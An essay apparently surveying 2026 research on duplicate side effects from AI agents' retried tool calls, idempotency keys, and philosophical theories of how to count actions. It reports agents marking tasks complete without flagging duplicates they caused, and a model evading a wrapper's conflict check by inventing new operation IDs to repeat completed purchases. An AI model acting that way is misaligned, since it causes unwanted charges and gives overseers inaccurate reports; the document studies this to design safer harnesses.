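The remaining duplicates came from agents that used the keys badly. When a late request and its retry had the same key, none of 432 retries caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of those retries caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates. A harness can prevent these mistakes by choosing the key itself and keeping it the same across retries. When every service supported keys and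 a layer attached them, 99% of episodes achieved exactly-once success, meaning that the agent completed the task and no effect occurred too often. Under the original contracts, even an ideal client with full information about requests under way reached only 87%, because it could not stop the network from delivering a request twice.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with other models and tasks in *UndoBench*. They ran each task once normally and once with a fault, then measured the recovery rate on tasks the agents could do normally. In the main test, a service completed an action but its reply was lost. With plain retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21% of cases. Attaching keys raised this to only 33%, because the services in just three of the twelve workflows recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made the services in all twelve recognise repeats, recovery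 reached 97%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. The 21 remaining failures occurred because the models produced invalid or empty output.

Keys were much less useful when a fault interrupted an action partway through. In four multi-step workflows, keys on individual calls led to no recoveries. Checking before retrying led to recovery in 26% of cases, all in a single workflow. In another workflow, an interrupted change to a code repository left a lock file that blocked further changes, and the agent had no suitable way to repair it. Li's agents created no duplicates from half-finished batches once keys were available, but the simulated services they used could resume a batch. A key can protect a multi-step operation only if the service links the key to the whole operation and tracks which steps are done.

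### Is waiting a good substitute?

A client that cannot use keys might wait longer before checking. Li tested this with software that held back any identical retry for a set time, then checked and resent only if it found nothing. When every late request took effect after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave 99% exactly-once success, and episodes took 3.8 simulated minutes on average. Keys, as the agents used them, gave 91%, so waiting is a good remedy if delays are short and have a known limit.

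Li then let the delay vary between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Method | Exactly-once success | Average time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Know exactly when the request will land | 99% | 19.5 minutes |
| Keys on every service | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys that the harness attaches | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

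The hour-long wait was longer than the delay in only 82% of cases. In the rest, any retry produced a duplicate, however careful the check. An agent with a key can resend at once and leave the service to recognise the repeat. The percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, but the first proof applies to any service that sets no limit on delays.

### Preventing a duplicate without learning what happened

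An agent may cause a duplicate without noticing it. In LIMBO's main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed no operations as uncertain, although the reporting tool prompted it to list any that were. The agents were not necessarily hiding anything. After a double delivery, for example, they had seen only a success. But someone reading the final report would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

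Even a system that prevents every duplicate may not have an accurate record of what happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this on software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The software logs each action before sending it, and the receiving service rejects repeats. After a crash, the software checks with the service whether the action took effect and updates its log. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses in different set-ups and injected faults at chosen points.

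In one test, the software crashed after the service had acted but before the log recorded it. The full system produced no duplicates and established the outcome every time. When Xu switched off only the step that checks the service for the outcome, there were still no duplicates, but all 100 actions remained ambiguous. The log showed an unfinished action, and the software neither sent it again nor assumed that it had succeeded. A follow-up experiment with lost and delayed replies gave the same result in all 199 completed trials.

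This doesn't contradict Li's second proof, in which the client keeps resending until the service returns the original outcome, so retrying also lets the client learn what happened. Xu's software did not resend, so it needed another way to find out. A service that silently drops repeats would also prevent duplicates, but it would leave the client unsure whether the chair is on order. Stripe's saved replies avoid this problem.

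The full system also had drawbacks. It handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It would not mark an action as complete unless the evidence was stored, so when Xu made that storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

Some outcomes may remain unresolved however well the software reasons. Zhu and colleagues built a planner that lists every situation compatible with the evidence so far. It allows an action only if that action would cause no new violation, such as a duplicate, in any of those situations, so it forbids even a retry that would probably be fine if one of them makes it a duplicate. The planner could certify that the task was complete in 28 of 37 test cases, and so could three simpler methods under the same safety rule. The planner started with a list of all the ways each service might behave, including when late requests could take effect.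 A real agent would usually have less information and might have to hand more cases to a person.

### The right number was fixed in advance

These experiments show what agents do when a particular fault occurs, but not how often it occurs in practice. The researchers injected the faults, and nearly all the services were simulated. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) used a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, but still injected the faults. Gupta also told the agent in the prompt to create exactly one issue and supplied the issue's text.

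The choice of faults in a test can favour one method. In UndoBench's main test, the service had always completed the action before its reply was lost, so never retrying was always safe. The method that checked before retrying could not see the result in seven of the twelve workflows. It declined to retry in those seven and got full marks for recovery. If the action had not happened, the same choice would have left the task undone. Li's paired trials avoid this problem because the same timeout occurs sometimes when the action has taken place and sometimes when it hasn't.

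The grading also assumes that someone has already decided how many effects each task needs. In LIMBO, a task might call for one post on each platform or one charge per customer, and the grader counts any extra effect as a duplicate. None of the twelve kinds of task calls for two identical effects, so a system that discarded every identical second request would lose no marks. UndoBench builds a similar assumption into its keys, which treat two identical calls within a task as one operation, as do the computed keys that AWS recommends for agents.

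## Who or what can say that two calls belong to one operation?

Idempotency keys work only if whatever assigns them can identify which operation a call belongs to. It can try to infer this from the call's content, its similarity in meaning to earlier calls, or its place in the agent's plan. Alternatively, the model can label each operation, or the harness or the principal can set the label outside the model.

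The table shows how many chairs the shop would send in each of the four cases, assuming that the shop recognises the labels and remembers them long enough, that both orders fall within one job, and that the model writes the order the same way both times.

| Source of the label | 1. Retry | 2. Redelivery | 3. Second order | 4. Forgotten order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the call | 1 | 1 | 1 (too few) | 1 |
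| Similarity of meaning | 1 | 1 | 1 (too few) | 1 |
| Step in the plan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 (too many) |
| Model's choice | 1 if the model reuses its label, otherwise 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 (too many) |
| Harness, one label per decision | 1 if the harness recognises the retry, otherwise 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 (too many) |
| Principal, one label per chair wanted | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *Chairs the principal wants* | *1* | *1* | *2* | *1* |

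The second order and the forgotten order differ only in how many chairs the manager wants, so a method without access to that number will get one of the two cases wrong.

### Comparing what the calls contain

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a framework for business software that labels calls by content. The developer of each tool lists the input fields that matter, and the software computes each call's key from them. By default, the tool recognises a repeated key for 24 hours.

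For an order, the developer might list the product, quantity and address as the fields that determine the key. The model could then reword the delivery note on a retry without changing the key. But separate orders for the manager's chair and the colleague's would still get the same key, as they do with AWS's computed keys, and the agent would report two successful orders although only one chair arrives.

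The developer could add a recipient field, which would separate these two orders because it records part of what each chair is for. The field wouldn't help a manager who orders one chair for the meeting room and later decides the room needs another.

### A test on agents' own errors

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, by Trofimov and Novikov, shows how content labels would have worked on failures that agents caused themselves. The recorded runs come from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps. Trofimov and Novikov listed 1,917 episodes in which an agent's program stopped with an error after at least one write (a call that changes data). They randomly drew 100 episodes from agents whose models came out before 2025 and 100 from agents with newer models.

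They then replayed each run and copied the apps' databases before the failed program, just after it, and at the end of the run. In 145 of the 200 episodes, the copies confirmed that the program had partly taken effect before it failed. Two language models independently judged whether the agent's later actions had made any change the task did not allow. The models agreed on 169 episodes, and the researchers used the databases to settle the rest.

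The researchers could determine the outcome in 143 of the confirmed cases. In 30 of those 143, the agent's recovery did harm that was still present at the end of the run. Older models account for most of the full list but only half of the sample. After correcting for this, Trofimov and Novikov estimate that harmful recoveries follow 24.6% of confirmed partial executions, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

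Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect. Four destroyed existing data, for example by emptying a cart the user had filled before the run. The other six made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering a product the task did not call for. Some of these may have been planning mistakes that the agent would have made without the error.

The 24.6% figure is weak evidence about today's agents, because only nine of the 200 episodes used models from 2026, one small open model supplied 77 of the 143 cases, and nearly all the confirmed cases came from the shopping app. The study is better evidence about which kinds of harm a label can prevent. The researchers compared the content of harmful writes with that of earlier successful calls in three ways. The strictest comparison used every argument except login details, a looser one ignored six optional settings, and the loosest used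 only the fields for the target, the quantity and the amount.

| | Every argument | Without optional settings | Target, quantity and amount only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful writes matched, of 132 | 100 | 104 | 118 |
| Recoveries with every harmful write matched, of 30 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Required writes also matched | 250 | 254 | 254 |

Much of the loosest comparison's advantage came from one task, in which an agent kept saving the same address under new names. That comparison matched these writes because it ignored names and streets, so it would also have treated a home address and an office address as the same. In each of the six recoveries that made a wrong change, every comparison missed at least one harmful write, because the wrong order or record was the first of its kind.

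The bottom row matters most for the question of identity. Even the strictest comparison matched 250 writes that the task required. These writes were exact repeats, so comparing their content more closely could not have distinguished them from duplicates.

### Comparing what the calls mean

Comparing the meanings of two calls can reveal a retry that the model has reworded. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a check that turns each call into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The check then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The post mentions thresholds of roughly 0.9 for nearly identical calls and 0.85 for calls with an equivalent purpose.

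Two identical orders have identical embeddings, so the separate order for the colleague's chair has a similarity of exactly 1 to the first order. A retry with a reworded delivery note scores slightly lower, even though it is the real repeat.

A language model can also act as the judge. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) prompts a model to check whether two calls use the same tool, whether their values are equivalent (as "NYC" and "New York" are), and whether the user would get the same result. Such a judge could match "Main St." with "Main Street", which a hash cannot do.

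*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 classifies pairs of calls. GPT-4.1 classified 97.6% of 1,602 identical pairs as equivalent and 93.9% of 343 pairs with the same tool but different arguments as contradictory. On 30 pairs that people also labelled, it agreed with them 96.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore seems able to judge whether two calls do the same thing. But even a perfect judge of equivalence could not distinguish a retry from a second order, because the two calls do the same thing in both cases.

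tianpan.co recommends using similarity only as a backup, and asking for confirmation when a call looks like a repeat. If the agent asks the manager "You already have this chair on order. Do you want another?", the answer separates the second order from the forgotten one. The similarity score then only determines when to ask, and the manager supplies the identity of the operation. This works as long as the agent asks someone who knows how many chairs the office wants, and not another model that sees only the two calls.

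### Using the call's place in the plan

The same post mainly recommends building the key from the agent's run ID, the step number and the tool name. Suppose that in run 88, step 4 of the agent's plan is to order the manager's chair and step 5 is to order the colleague's. The keys are then `88:4:place_order` and `88:5:place_order`, so the shop sends two chairs even though the orders are identical. If the order in step 4 times out, the retry reuses step 4's key, even if the model now writes the address differently.

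Stripe and AWS would reject that reworded retry because its details have changed. The harness can avoid this by saving the original request and resending it unchanged.

This method fails for the forgotten order. After losing part of its history, the agent writes a new plan in which buying a chair is step 9. The key is now `88:9:place_order`, which the shop has never received, so it sends another chair. tianpan.co acknowledges that if an agent decides to send the same email at two points in its plan, the step numbers differ and the email goes out twice.

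A harness could narrow the gap by keeping the to-do list itself and labelling each purchase with its item number. If "buy a chair" is still item 4 when the agent returns to it, the label is the same and the shop recognises the repeat. The method depends on the list staying the same while the agent changes its plans. Reusing a number could cause the opposite error, because if the harness gave number 4 to a later, identical purchase, the shop would discard an order that somebody wanted.

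Steps are also hard to number when an agent writes programs, as the AppWorld agents did. One program may contain several purchases, and after an error the agent may rewrite it with the calls in a different order. The third call in the new program may not correspond to the third call in the old one.

An agent may also repeat a step either because of an error or because it got a valid result but wants a fresh attempt, and tianpan.co distinguishes the two. For example, an agent designing a logo might send the same request twice to get two drafts. If both requests carry the same label because they belong to one step, the second returns the first draft again. The harness therefore needs the reason for the repeat to choose between the old label and a new one.

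### Letting the model choose the label

The model has access to its instructions and whatever remains of its history, so it might be able to identify which operation a call belongs to. Trofimov and Novikov tested this in a small pilot with 17 of their AppWorld episodes. In ten, the original agent's recovery had done harm, and in the other seven some repetition was legitimate. The researchers replayed each run up to the error and let gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, continue from there.

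The model could make calls through a wrapper that required an operation ID. The wrapper treated these IDs like idempotency keys and reported a conflict if the model reused an ID with different arguments. The researchers compared five set-ups.

| Set-up | Episodes | Harmful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 17 | 6 |
| Wrapper records the IDs but doesn't act on them | 17 | 6 or 7 |
| Wrapper enforces the IDs | 17 | 5 |
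| Researchers supply IDs for the calls in the failed program | 10 | 4 |
| Wrapper enforces the IDs and blocks calls that go around it | 17 | 7 |

None of the set-ups detectably reduced harm. The model often bypassed the wrapper, as it did for 503 of 823 write requests in the third set-up, but harm did not fall even in the fifth set-up, which prevented all bypassing. Where blocking had turned a harmless recovery into a harmful one, every harmful call either had a new ID or made a wrong change for the first time.

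The fourth set-up is especially informative because the completed calls already had correct IDs. Three times, the wrapper correctly reported a conflict when the model tried to repeat completed work. Each time, the model bypassed the check by giving the call a new ID. The pilot covered only 17 episodes with one model and one prompt, so it cannot show how common this is, and better instructions might lead the model to reuse IDs more often.

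Trofimov and Novikov report that *When to Cross the Rubicon*, a 2026 study by Mohammadi and colleagues on duplicated effects after crashes, also found newly made keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. That study proposes that the runtime, the software that manages the agent's steps, should be responsible for an operation's identity. In LIMBO, by contrast, agents that had attached a key to a late request changed it on only two retries.

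RetryBench suggests that a model's choice of key can also depend on wording that should make no difference. Liu and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) to make a single decision after a timeout. The task was to create one item on a software platform, such as an issue or a release. A lookup had found nothing, but the researchers warned in the prompt that the lookup could be out of date and that the original request might still take effect. They also provided the original request's key and explained that resending with that key was safe, while a different key offered no protection.

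In some versions, the prompt contained an extra line with a second key, a decoy that was useless for this request. The researchers varied only how that line described the decoy key. Luna's 40 decisions under each description were as follows.

| Description of the decoy | Reused the valid key | Used the decoy | Left the task unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
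| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Sol and Terra reused the valid key in all 40 decisions under every description. Luna showed the same pattern with new wordings, reusing the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the decoy had a name like "Possible recovery key" and in 113 of 120 when it had a neutral name like "Another key string". Liu and colleagues suggest that "recovery key" may prompt a model to use the key for recovery. The unrelated key caused no duplicates, but it led Luna to leave nearly half the tasks unresolved.

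The tasks were artificial, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. They designed the decoy as a stress test and did not estimate how often real agents encounter one, though a tool log could easily contain keys from other operations. The results for Sol and Terra show that models can avoid the mistake, but a label that a model chooses can still be wrong if the model misreads other material in its context.

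### When is a retry justified?

RetryBench scores each decision by whether the agent had good grounds for it, whatever the result. A retry is justified under either of two conditions:

```
the key sent with the retry is guaranteed to prevent
a second effect of the same original operation
    OR
in every situation that fits the evidence,
the first attempt has ended without any effect
```

The first condition holds only while the service still stores the key. An empty order list meets the second condition only if it also rules out orders that have been sent but not yet listed.

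In the chair example, an empty list after a timeout fits three situations. The next table shows how many chairs end up on order.

| Agent's choice | First order failed for good | First order is still on its way | Shop has the order but the list lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with another key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't resend | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Resending without the original key is unjustified even if the first order did fail and the office gets exactly one chair, so scoring has to consider more than the outcome. When the decoy was a "Candidate recovery key", Liu and colleagues replayed Luna's 40 decisions in all three situations, giving 120 outcomes. The agent completed the task with exactly one effect in 41 of them, but 11 of those 41 came from unjustified retries that happened to work.

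The rule can settle whether a retry is safe, but only if somebody already knows the call is a retry. It refers to "the same original operation" without giving a way to identify that operation. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov also assume the operation is known, since their notation records every attempt together with the operation it belongs to. An agent placing the colleague's order is not retrying anything, and if it reused the earlier key to be safe, the colleague would get no chair. An agent that has forgotten the first order doesn't know there is an earlier operation it could duplicate.

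### Fixing the label outside the model

Trofimov and Novikov conclude that a system should not rely only on the model for its labels. Xu's fault-injection study tested the alternative, in which the runtime gives each action an identifier and combines it with a hash of the action's details to make the key. In 200 trials with crashes or replayed requests, this system had no repeated effects, compared with 117 in each of three simpler ones.

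The simpler systems had no lasting record of actions and no way to suppress replays, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the identifier. Because Xu replayed recorded responses, the model could not reword a call or decide on it again. The experiment had also already established which action each response belonged to.

An agent's harness has to determine for itself whether two calls belong to one operation. If it automatically resends a request after a timeout, the request is a retry and the harness can keep the key. If the model writes a new call after seeing the timeout, the harness has to work out whether that call repeats the earlier one. It can compare their content, use the step number or ask the model, though each method has its own weaknesses. A fixed label prevents the model from changing a key by accident, but the harness still needs a reason to attach that label to a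 particular call.

The principal can supply an identifier for each operation. Suppose the office gives every approved purchase a number. The manager's chair is purchase 17 and the colleague's is purchase 18. The harness runs a separate session of the agent for each purchase and builds the key for placing the order from the purchase number. In case 1, the retry carries the key for purchase 17 again, and in case 2, the network's copy of the request carries it too. In case 3, the two purchases have different keys, so the shop sells two chairs. In case 4, the agent forgets that it has bought the chair and orders it again, but it is still working on purchase 17, so the order carries the same key and the shop returns the first confirmation.

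This method gets all four cases right because the label records a decision that the office made before the agent called the shop. But if one session handles both purchases, the model must identify which purchase each call is for, and a mistake could leave the colleague without a chair. If purchase 17 covers two chairs, the agent must either place one order for two or have two labels. Every agent that works on the purchase must also have its number. AWS advises an agent delegating part of a job to another agent to pass on the parent job's key or a key derived from it in a repeatable way.

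The method also assumes that the office has correctly decided whether it is making one purchase or two. If two employees each register a purchase for the same missing chair, the shop will send two chairs. What makes something one intention rather than two is a separate question, which philosophers have also studied in people.

### How annotators decide what counts as the same action

Researchers face a similar problem when they divide recordings of agents into actions and label them. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) sets out 24 kinds of action for customer-service agents in a simulated shop. It defines each kind by its immediate goal, its main output, the change of state it causes, and the conditions that must hold beforehand. The wording of a message and the tool the agent used can describe an action, but they do not determine its kind.

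Under this definition, several lookup calls can together form one action, gathering records. A single message can also contain two actions. For example, an agent might present options by telling a customer that a product is available in blue, then request a decision by asking whether to change the order.

The manager's and the colleague's orders for chairs have the same goal, output, change and preconditions when described in general terms, so by these four features they are the same act type. The protocol records each occurrence separately, so they remain two act tokens. It also allows several events to make up one occurrence, so an annotator could record a timed-out order and its retry as one action. But the four features define kinds of action, so the annotator cannot use them to decide when two calls form one occurrence.

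The annotations were highly repeatable. Two separate runs of a language model labelled the same 32 recordings and produced 499 and 491 records. Li and colleagues doubled the number of records that matched in both position and label, then divided by the total of 990 to get an overlap of 0.982. This doesn't show that the labels were correct, since no person had labelled the recordings. When the researchers replaced all 24 labels with a single one, the overlap was 0.986, so most of the agreement was about where actions occur. Simple rules based on the tool's name also reproduced nearly all the labels for tool calls. The purpose was usually clear from the choice of tool, so these recordings did not test the harder case of one call that can serve several purposes.

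In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) present a memory system for agents and examine whether better memory leads to fewer pointless actions. To do this, they need to separate useless repetition from necessary repetition. They count an action as redundant if it reveals nothing new, makes no change that matters to the task and prepares for no later step. Annotators judge this only from what the agent could have known at the time, so searching a drawer that turns out to be empty is not redundant.

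The developers sort redundant actions into five categories.

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Re-observation | Looks again at something it has already seen |
| Unnecessary search | Keeps searching after finding the target's location |
| Unnecessary manipulation | Changes something in a way that is irrelevant or harmful to the task |
| Failed retry | Tries again without dealing with what caused the failure |
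| Repeated operation | Brings about an effect that it has already achieved and that still holds |

Trying a locked door again without a key is a failed retry, and opening a door that is already open is a repeated operation. Many identical actions are neither. An agent that needs two objects must pick up one and then another, a miner may have to strike the same rock several times, and an agent that has changed a room may need to look around it again. Trying the locked door again after finding the key is also legitimate.

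Memory made a large difference to some of these categories. In a simulated household, failed retries made up 20.06% of all actions by an agent using PABU, an earlier system that stores memory as written summaries, while LAMB's agent made none. Ding and colleagues attribute this to summaries that record an action but omit whether it worked. A shopping agent with such a memory might know that it had tried to buy a chair but not whether it had succeeded.

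The definition of a repeated operation explains why content labels matched so many required calls in AppWorld. Adding a product to the cart again is redundant while the product is still there, because the earlier effect still holds, but the same call is necessary after the agent has emptied the cart. An annotator can tell the two calls apart by looking at the cart. The shop's records are not enough to classify a second order for a chair, however, because whether the first order achieved the goal depends on whether the manager wanted one chair or two.

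## Do theories of action say how many acts there are?

Philosophers have long debated how many things a person does on a given occasion. Some have proposed exact rules for deciding when two acts are really one, and such a rule might settle whether an agent's two calls make one purchase or two.

Anscombe (1957) introduced the standard example in *Intention*. A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. The pump fills the water tank of a house, and the water is poisoned and will kill the people who live there. Is the man doing four things (moving his arm, operating the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the household) or only one?

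### One act under many descriptions

Anscombe counts one act when someone poisons a household by pumping water into its tank. Pfeifer (1989) quotes her reasoning in *Actions and Other Events*, a book about the debate that followed. Moving an arm while holding the pump handle is, in these circumstances, operating the pump. It is also filling the tank and poisoning the household, given where the pipe leads and what the water contains. These are four descriptions of the same act, and each takes in more of the circumstances than the one before.

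The descriptions also have an order. If asked why he is moving his arm, the man may answer that he is operating the pump. If asked why he is doing that, he may say he is filling the tank, and then that he is poisoning the household. Each answer redescribes the same act by its purpose. Anscombe thinks we can speak equally well of four intentions or of one, the last in the series.

An act can be intentional under one description and not under another. In the Greek story, Oedipus hits a stranger without knowing that the stranger is his father. He hits a man intentionally and his father unintentionally, but these are one action, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, gives another example. A man who saws a plank may not know that it belongs to Smith, but sawing the plank and sawing Smith's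 plank are the same action.

This idea helps describe how the four ways of ordering a chair differ. When the manager wants a chair for a colleague too, the agent's later call is intentional under the description "ordering a second chair". When the agent has forgotten its earlier purchase, the same call is intentional under "ordering the chair the office needs" but not under "ordering a second chair". (Whether a language model has intentions is a separate question, but its instructions and stated plan can stand in for them here.) The shop receives only "one chair, $40", which fits the call in both cases and omits the description that would distinguish them.

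### Davidson's tests for one event

The American philosopher Donald Davidson developed Anscombe's answer into a general theory. In his best-known example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions.

Davidson argues for this with the case of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do. Her movement causes the king's death, but it doesn't cause a further act of killing him. To say that she killed him is to say that she did something that caused his death, and what she did was move her hand. Davidson concludes that all our acts are movements of our bodies (in a broad sense that includes standing still), and that "the rest is up to nature". An AI agent's tool call can play the same role as the queen's hand movement,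 since the agent brings about everything else by making the call.

If two descriptions can pick out one event, there should be a test for when they do. In 1969, Davidson proposed that x and y are one event if they share all their causes and all their effects, and otherwise are two:

```
x = y   if and only if, for every event z,
    z caused x exactly when z caused y, and
    x caused z exactly when y caused z
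```

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* explains why this test is circular. To decide whether Brutus's stabbing of Caesar was the same event as his killing of Caesar, we have to check whether they had the same causes. But causes are events too, so to decide whether a cause of the stabbing was also a cause of the killing, we have to identify that cause by its effects. Those effects include the stabbing and the killing, the events we were trying to compare.

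Davidson accepted this criticism when the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made it, and he adopted Quine's alternative, that events are identical if and only if they occupy the same place at the same time. Davidson had earlier described a difficulty for this test. A metal ball may turn through 35 degrees and grow warmer during the same minute. Both changes involve the whole ball for the whole minute, so by this test they are one event, although they seem to be two. Davidson suggested that both might be identical with the combined motions of the ball's particles, which would make the result less strange. The encyclopedia treats the ball as a serious counterexample but points out that rival theories also have odd results.

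Neither difficulty affects a call at 10:02 and another at 10:03, since the hard cases for these tests are events that coincide. The two calls happen at different times, so Quine's test counts two events. They also have different causes, because a timeout at 10:02:30 can cause the later call but not the earlier one.

### Goldman's acts and how they generate one another

Alvin Goldman rejected the idea that the man at the pump does only one thing. In his theory, an act type is a property that an agent can have at a time, such as mowing the lawn. An act token is a particular agent's having that property at a particular time. Tokens are identical if and only if they have the same agent, property and time. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, since people sometimes flip a switch when the bulb is broken. Someone who does both therefore performs two acts, even with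 one finger movement.

One argument for this view relies on the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Suppose a man pulls a trigger and kills somebody. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that the killing caused the gun to fire. The lecture notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) reply on Davidson's behalf that this claim sounds strange but is true if the killing consisted in pulling the trigger.

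Goldman also points to the word "by". John turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light. The relation runs one way, and nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself, so the two acts must differ.

If the acts differ, they are still closely connected, and Goldman has to explain how. He calls the connection "level generation" and distinguishes four kinds. The last column of the table extends his account to the chair.

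| Kind | What connects the acts | Goldman's examples | With the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One act has an effect, and the other consists in causing that effect | Flipping a switch, turning on a light | Sending an order, charging a card |
| Conventional | A rule makes one act count as the other | Extending an arm from a car window, signalling for a turn | Sending an order, accepting the shop's terms |
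| Simple | The circumstances make it true that the agent also does the other act | Jumping 6 feet 3 inches, outjumping George, who jumped 6 feet | Ordering a chair while one is already on order, ordering a second chair |
| Augmentation | The other description adds a manner or circumstance | Running a mile, running it at 8 miles per hour | Ordering a chair, ordering it by express delivery |

The forgotten order is a case of simple generation. Because the office already has a chair on order, the agent orders a second chair by ordering a chair. For Davidson, ordering the second chair is a further description of the call, and for Goldman it is a further act. On both views the agent ordered a second chair, but it would also have done so if the manager had wanted two.

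The usual objection to Goldman is that he counts too many acts. If somebody strolls leisurely, the stroll and the leisurely stroll involve different properties, so on his theory they are different acts. Jaegwon Kim, who defended a similar theory of events, replied that the leisurely stroll includes the stroll, as a table includes its top. According to the encyclopedia, this comparison is unconvincing because a table has parts that its top lacks, while the stroll and the leisurely stroll occupy exactly the same stretch of space and time.

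Pfeifer raises a different problem for causal generation. According to Goldman, a killing consists in causing a death. But pulling the trigger also causes the death, so it is unclear what makes the killing a separate act. If Goldman answers that the two phrases differ in meaning, Anscombe and Davidson can agree, since they never claimed that different descriptions have the same meaning.

### Acts with parts and the time of a killing

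Judith Jarvis Thomson, Irving Thalberg and Carl Ginet took positions between these two. They hold that an act can have a movement and some of its effects as parts. Ulatowski (2008), in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, describes Ginet's version as a set of nested acts. Turning on a light contains flipping the switch, which contains moving a finger.

Theories that count acts by their parts give an intermediate count. In *Action individuation*, Maher (2011) explains that on such views, moving a hand and moving it swiftly are one act because "swiftly" adds no new part, but moving a hand and alerting a prowler are two because the second includes the prowler's alarm. Maher objects that the rules for deciding which descriptions add a part seem designed to avoid the problems of the other two theories, with no independent reason behind them.

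A puzzle about when a killing happens shows how the theories differ. Donald shoots Alvin at noon, and Alvin dies of the wound at midnight. If the shooting was the killing, as Davidson holds, then Donald killed Alvin twelve hours before Alvin died.

Davidson accepts this conclusion and tries to make it less surprising. He imagines someone on Earth poisoning the water tank of a spaceship, so that a traveller drinks from it on Mars and dies. The act was over when the pouring stopped. It was already an act that would cause a death, although nobody could be sure of that yet, and people start calling it a killing only once the death has happened or looks certain.

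Goldman can say that the shooting and the killing are two acts, but he has trouble dating the killing. He requires that when two acts are connected by generation, neither comes after the other. It must therefore be wrong to say that Donald shot Alvin and later killed him, so Goldman can't simply date the killing to midnight.

On the part-whole view, the killing begins with the shot and ends with the death. This avoids saying that the killing is complete while Alvin is still alive, but it means that Donald is still killing Alvin at six o'clock, when Donald may be asleep. Davidson's example of the queen is a good argument against this. Although the events leading to Alvin's death are still under way at six, Donald has finished acting.

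An order that arrives late raises the same puzzle. Suppose the agent sends an order for a chair at 10:02:00 and it takes effect at 10:03:30. For Davidson, the agent ordered the chair at 10:02:00, although neither the agent nor the shop could have known this at 10:02:35. On the part-whole view, the agent was still ordering the chair at 10:02:35. Recording both the sending time and the effect time in a log can avoid the dispute.

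### Many descriptions or many happenings

Philosophers disagree about how many acts the man at the pump performs when he moves his arm. Deduplication usually starts from the opposite situation, in which two calls clearly happened at different times but a single description fits both.

The philosophical question does come up within a single purchase. A model writes a tool call, the harness sends a request, the shop creates an order and the bank charges a card. Four logs may each record this differently. An overseer who added up the entries would count four actions, although only one chair was ordered. On Davidson's theory, adding them is a mistake because the entries describe one act and its effects. Goldman would accept four acts but connect them by generation, so he wouldn't count four purchases either.

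In a retry, a wanted second order and a forgotten order, the agent makes two calls at different times, and both theories count the calls as two acts. Davidson does so because the calls have different times and causes. Goldman does so because the times differ, even though the agent and the property are the same. Neither count helps a shop distinguish these cases, where it most needs to, or work out how many chairs somebody wanted, because neither theory was built to group separate acts by their purpose.

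Davidson considered repetition in a reply to Roderick Chisholm, who held that a single event can occur more than once. If somebody dropped a saucer of mud last night and did it again tonight, we say that the same thing happened again. Davidson thinks this usually means only that something similar happened. Similarly, "Jones bought a leopard, and Smith bought the same thing" doesn't normally mean that they own one leopard between them. But he allows that separate events can be parts of one larger event, as games are parts of a chess tournament.

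On the part-whole view, a timed-out order and its retry could be two parts of one larger act of buying the chair. But the view then needs a rule for when separate acts form a whole, and Ulatowski argues that Ginet lacks a satisfactory one. In his example, a woman cooks dinner on Monday and attends a conference two weeks later. These don't make up one act, because neither is a means to the other and they serve no common end, yet he thinks Ginet's criteria could count them as one.

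Ulatowski's remarks suggest a better rule, that acts belong together if they serve a common end. This joins the order and its retry, which both serve to get the manager a chair. But it also joins the manager's order and the colleague's if both serve to furnish the office, and that larger act requires two chairs. So even when we know that two calls are parts of one act, we still need to know how many chairs the act requires.

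### One sending and two charges

In redelivery, the agent sends one order and the network delivers it twice. If the shop doesn't recognise the repeat and charges the card both times, the theories disagree about how many acts the agent has performed.

The lecture notes contain a case with the same structure. John's piano playing both wakes Smith and puts Jones to sleep. The theories differ on whether waking Smith and putting Jones to sleep are separate acts.

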